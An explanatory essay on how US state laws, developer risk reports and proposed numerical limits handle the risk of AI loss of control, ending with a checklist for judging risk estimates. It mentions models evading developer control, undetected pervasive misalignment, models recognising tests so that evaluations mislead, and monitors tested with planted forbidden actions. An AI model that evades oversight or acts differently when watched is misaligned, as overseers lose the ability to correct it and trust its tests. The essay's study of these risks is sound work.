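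Three American states have passed very similar laws. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law sets no probability at which a risk becomes material, and the words "single incident" seem to exclude a gradual loss of control.

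The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses almost the same definition and requires developers to describe their methods "in detail". Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office make further rules.

Illinois adds an independent audit, beginning in 2028, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among the three states. In an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. A company could pass such an audit by faithfully applying a poor method for assessing risk.

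None of the three states' rules on frameworks and risk assessments requires a probability.

### What developers publish

Anthropic describes the risk from misalignment in words, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk has risen by a tenth or tenfold when the description changes. In August 2026 it raised its assessment of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a document accompanying a new model on 1 September, Anthropic explained that it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

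Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its assessment with claims, some of which resemble parts of a fault tree. One, about the probability of a cause, is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". Another, about the barriers, is that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Reading these phrases as 5% and 60% gives a 2% chance of unmitigated harm, while reading them as 1% and 70% gives 0.3%.

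The "very unlikely" estimate rests on four weaker claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". These are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of the current models' behaviour. Combining four weak arguments into a strong one is reasonable unless the same problem could undermine several of them. For instance, if models recognise when they are being tested, both the current tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. An online commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, adds that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one cybersecurity incident when it published the report.

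METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms.

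OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025 relied on thresholds for what a model can do. One of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares both frameworks with the EU code. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) found that published assessments by all three companies were largely limited to measuring capabilities. Those measurements don't give a probability of losing control or a verbal level of that risk.

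### Should there be a numerical limit?

Supporters of numerical limits argue that a number is harder for a company to reinterpret than a word like "low" when the limit becomes inconvenient. A limit on the probability of harm would also directly address what people care about, which a limit on capabilities does only indirectly. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests a similar system for AI, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

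One argument against this is that it implies false precision. Suppose a government wanted to keep the total risk of losing control by the end of 2070 below 1%, and divided this equally among five developers over 44 years. Each would have to keep its risk below about 1 in 22,000 a year, and no current method could show that a developer had done so. If a developer's safety argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the annual risk were 10% if it was, that alone would contribute a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year.

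A limit also gives developers a reason to choose whichever diagram produces the lowest number. A developer with the 2026 estimate could meet a 5% limit just by redrawing shutdown as a barrier instead of a threat. An auditor could object, but would have no agreed standard to appeal to.

Finally, people dispute the inputs. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the Challenger accident, argues that rough probabilities from experts are unavoidable in managing risk, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so acting on them doesn't require a rule that would let anyone block a project by claiming a tiny chance of a large enough disaster. This is a good reason to act on uncertain estimates, but a regulator enforcing a limit still has to decide whose estimate to use.

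The arguments against a limit on the total risk are stronger for now. Limits on individual safeguards are more practical, because people can test whether a safeguard meets them. For example, a regulator could require a monitor to miss no more than 1% of planted forbidden actions. About 300 trials without a miss would support the claim that it meets this limit. An independent tester should choose the actions, since a developer could otherwise plant easy ones.

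Regulators could combine such limits with fixed rules, such as a rule that no single password may defeat both the monitor and the shutdown procedure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found that all five industries it examined, including aviation and finance, combine probabilities with fixed rules. It cautions that firm guarantees are harder to give for AI because developers do not design a model's internal workings piece by piece.

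### A checklist for reading an estimate

- **Definition:** What exactly has to happen, and do reversible cases count? An estimate of extinction is not an estimate of loss of control.
- **Period:** By what date, or is it a risk per year? Convert estimates to the same period before comparing them.
- **Logic:** Which causes have to occur together, and which are enough alone? Look for missing routes and for outcomes that overlap.
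- **Source of inputs:** Did each figure come from a test, an expert or a guess? Check that nobody has used a published total as the probability of a single cause.
- **Dependence:** Did the analyst multiply the barriers' overall failure rates? If so, recalculate with the lowest failure rate on each path to see how high the answer could go.
- **Interval:** Does the range cover different diagrams and correlated inputs, or only independent errors in the numbers?
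- **Independent review:** Has someone outside the organisation checked the work, with access to the evidence and the freedom to publish? A separate estimate by a second team is better still.
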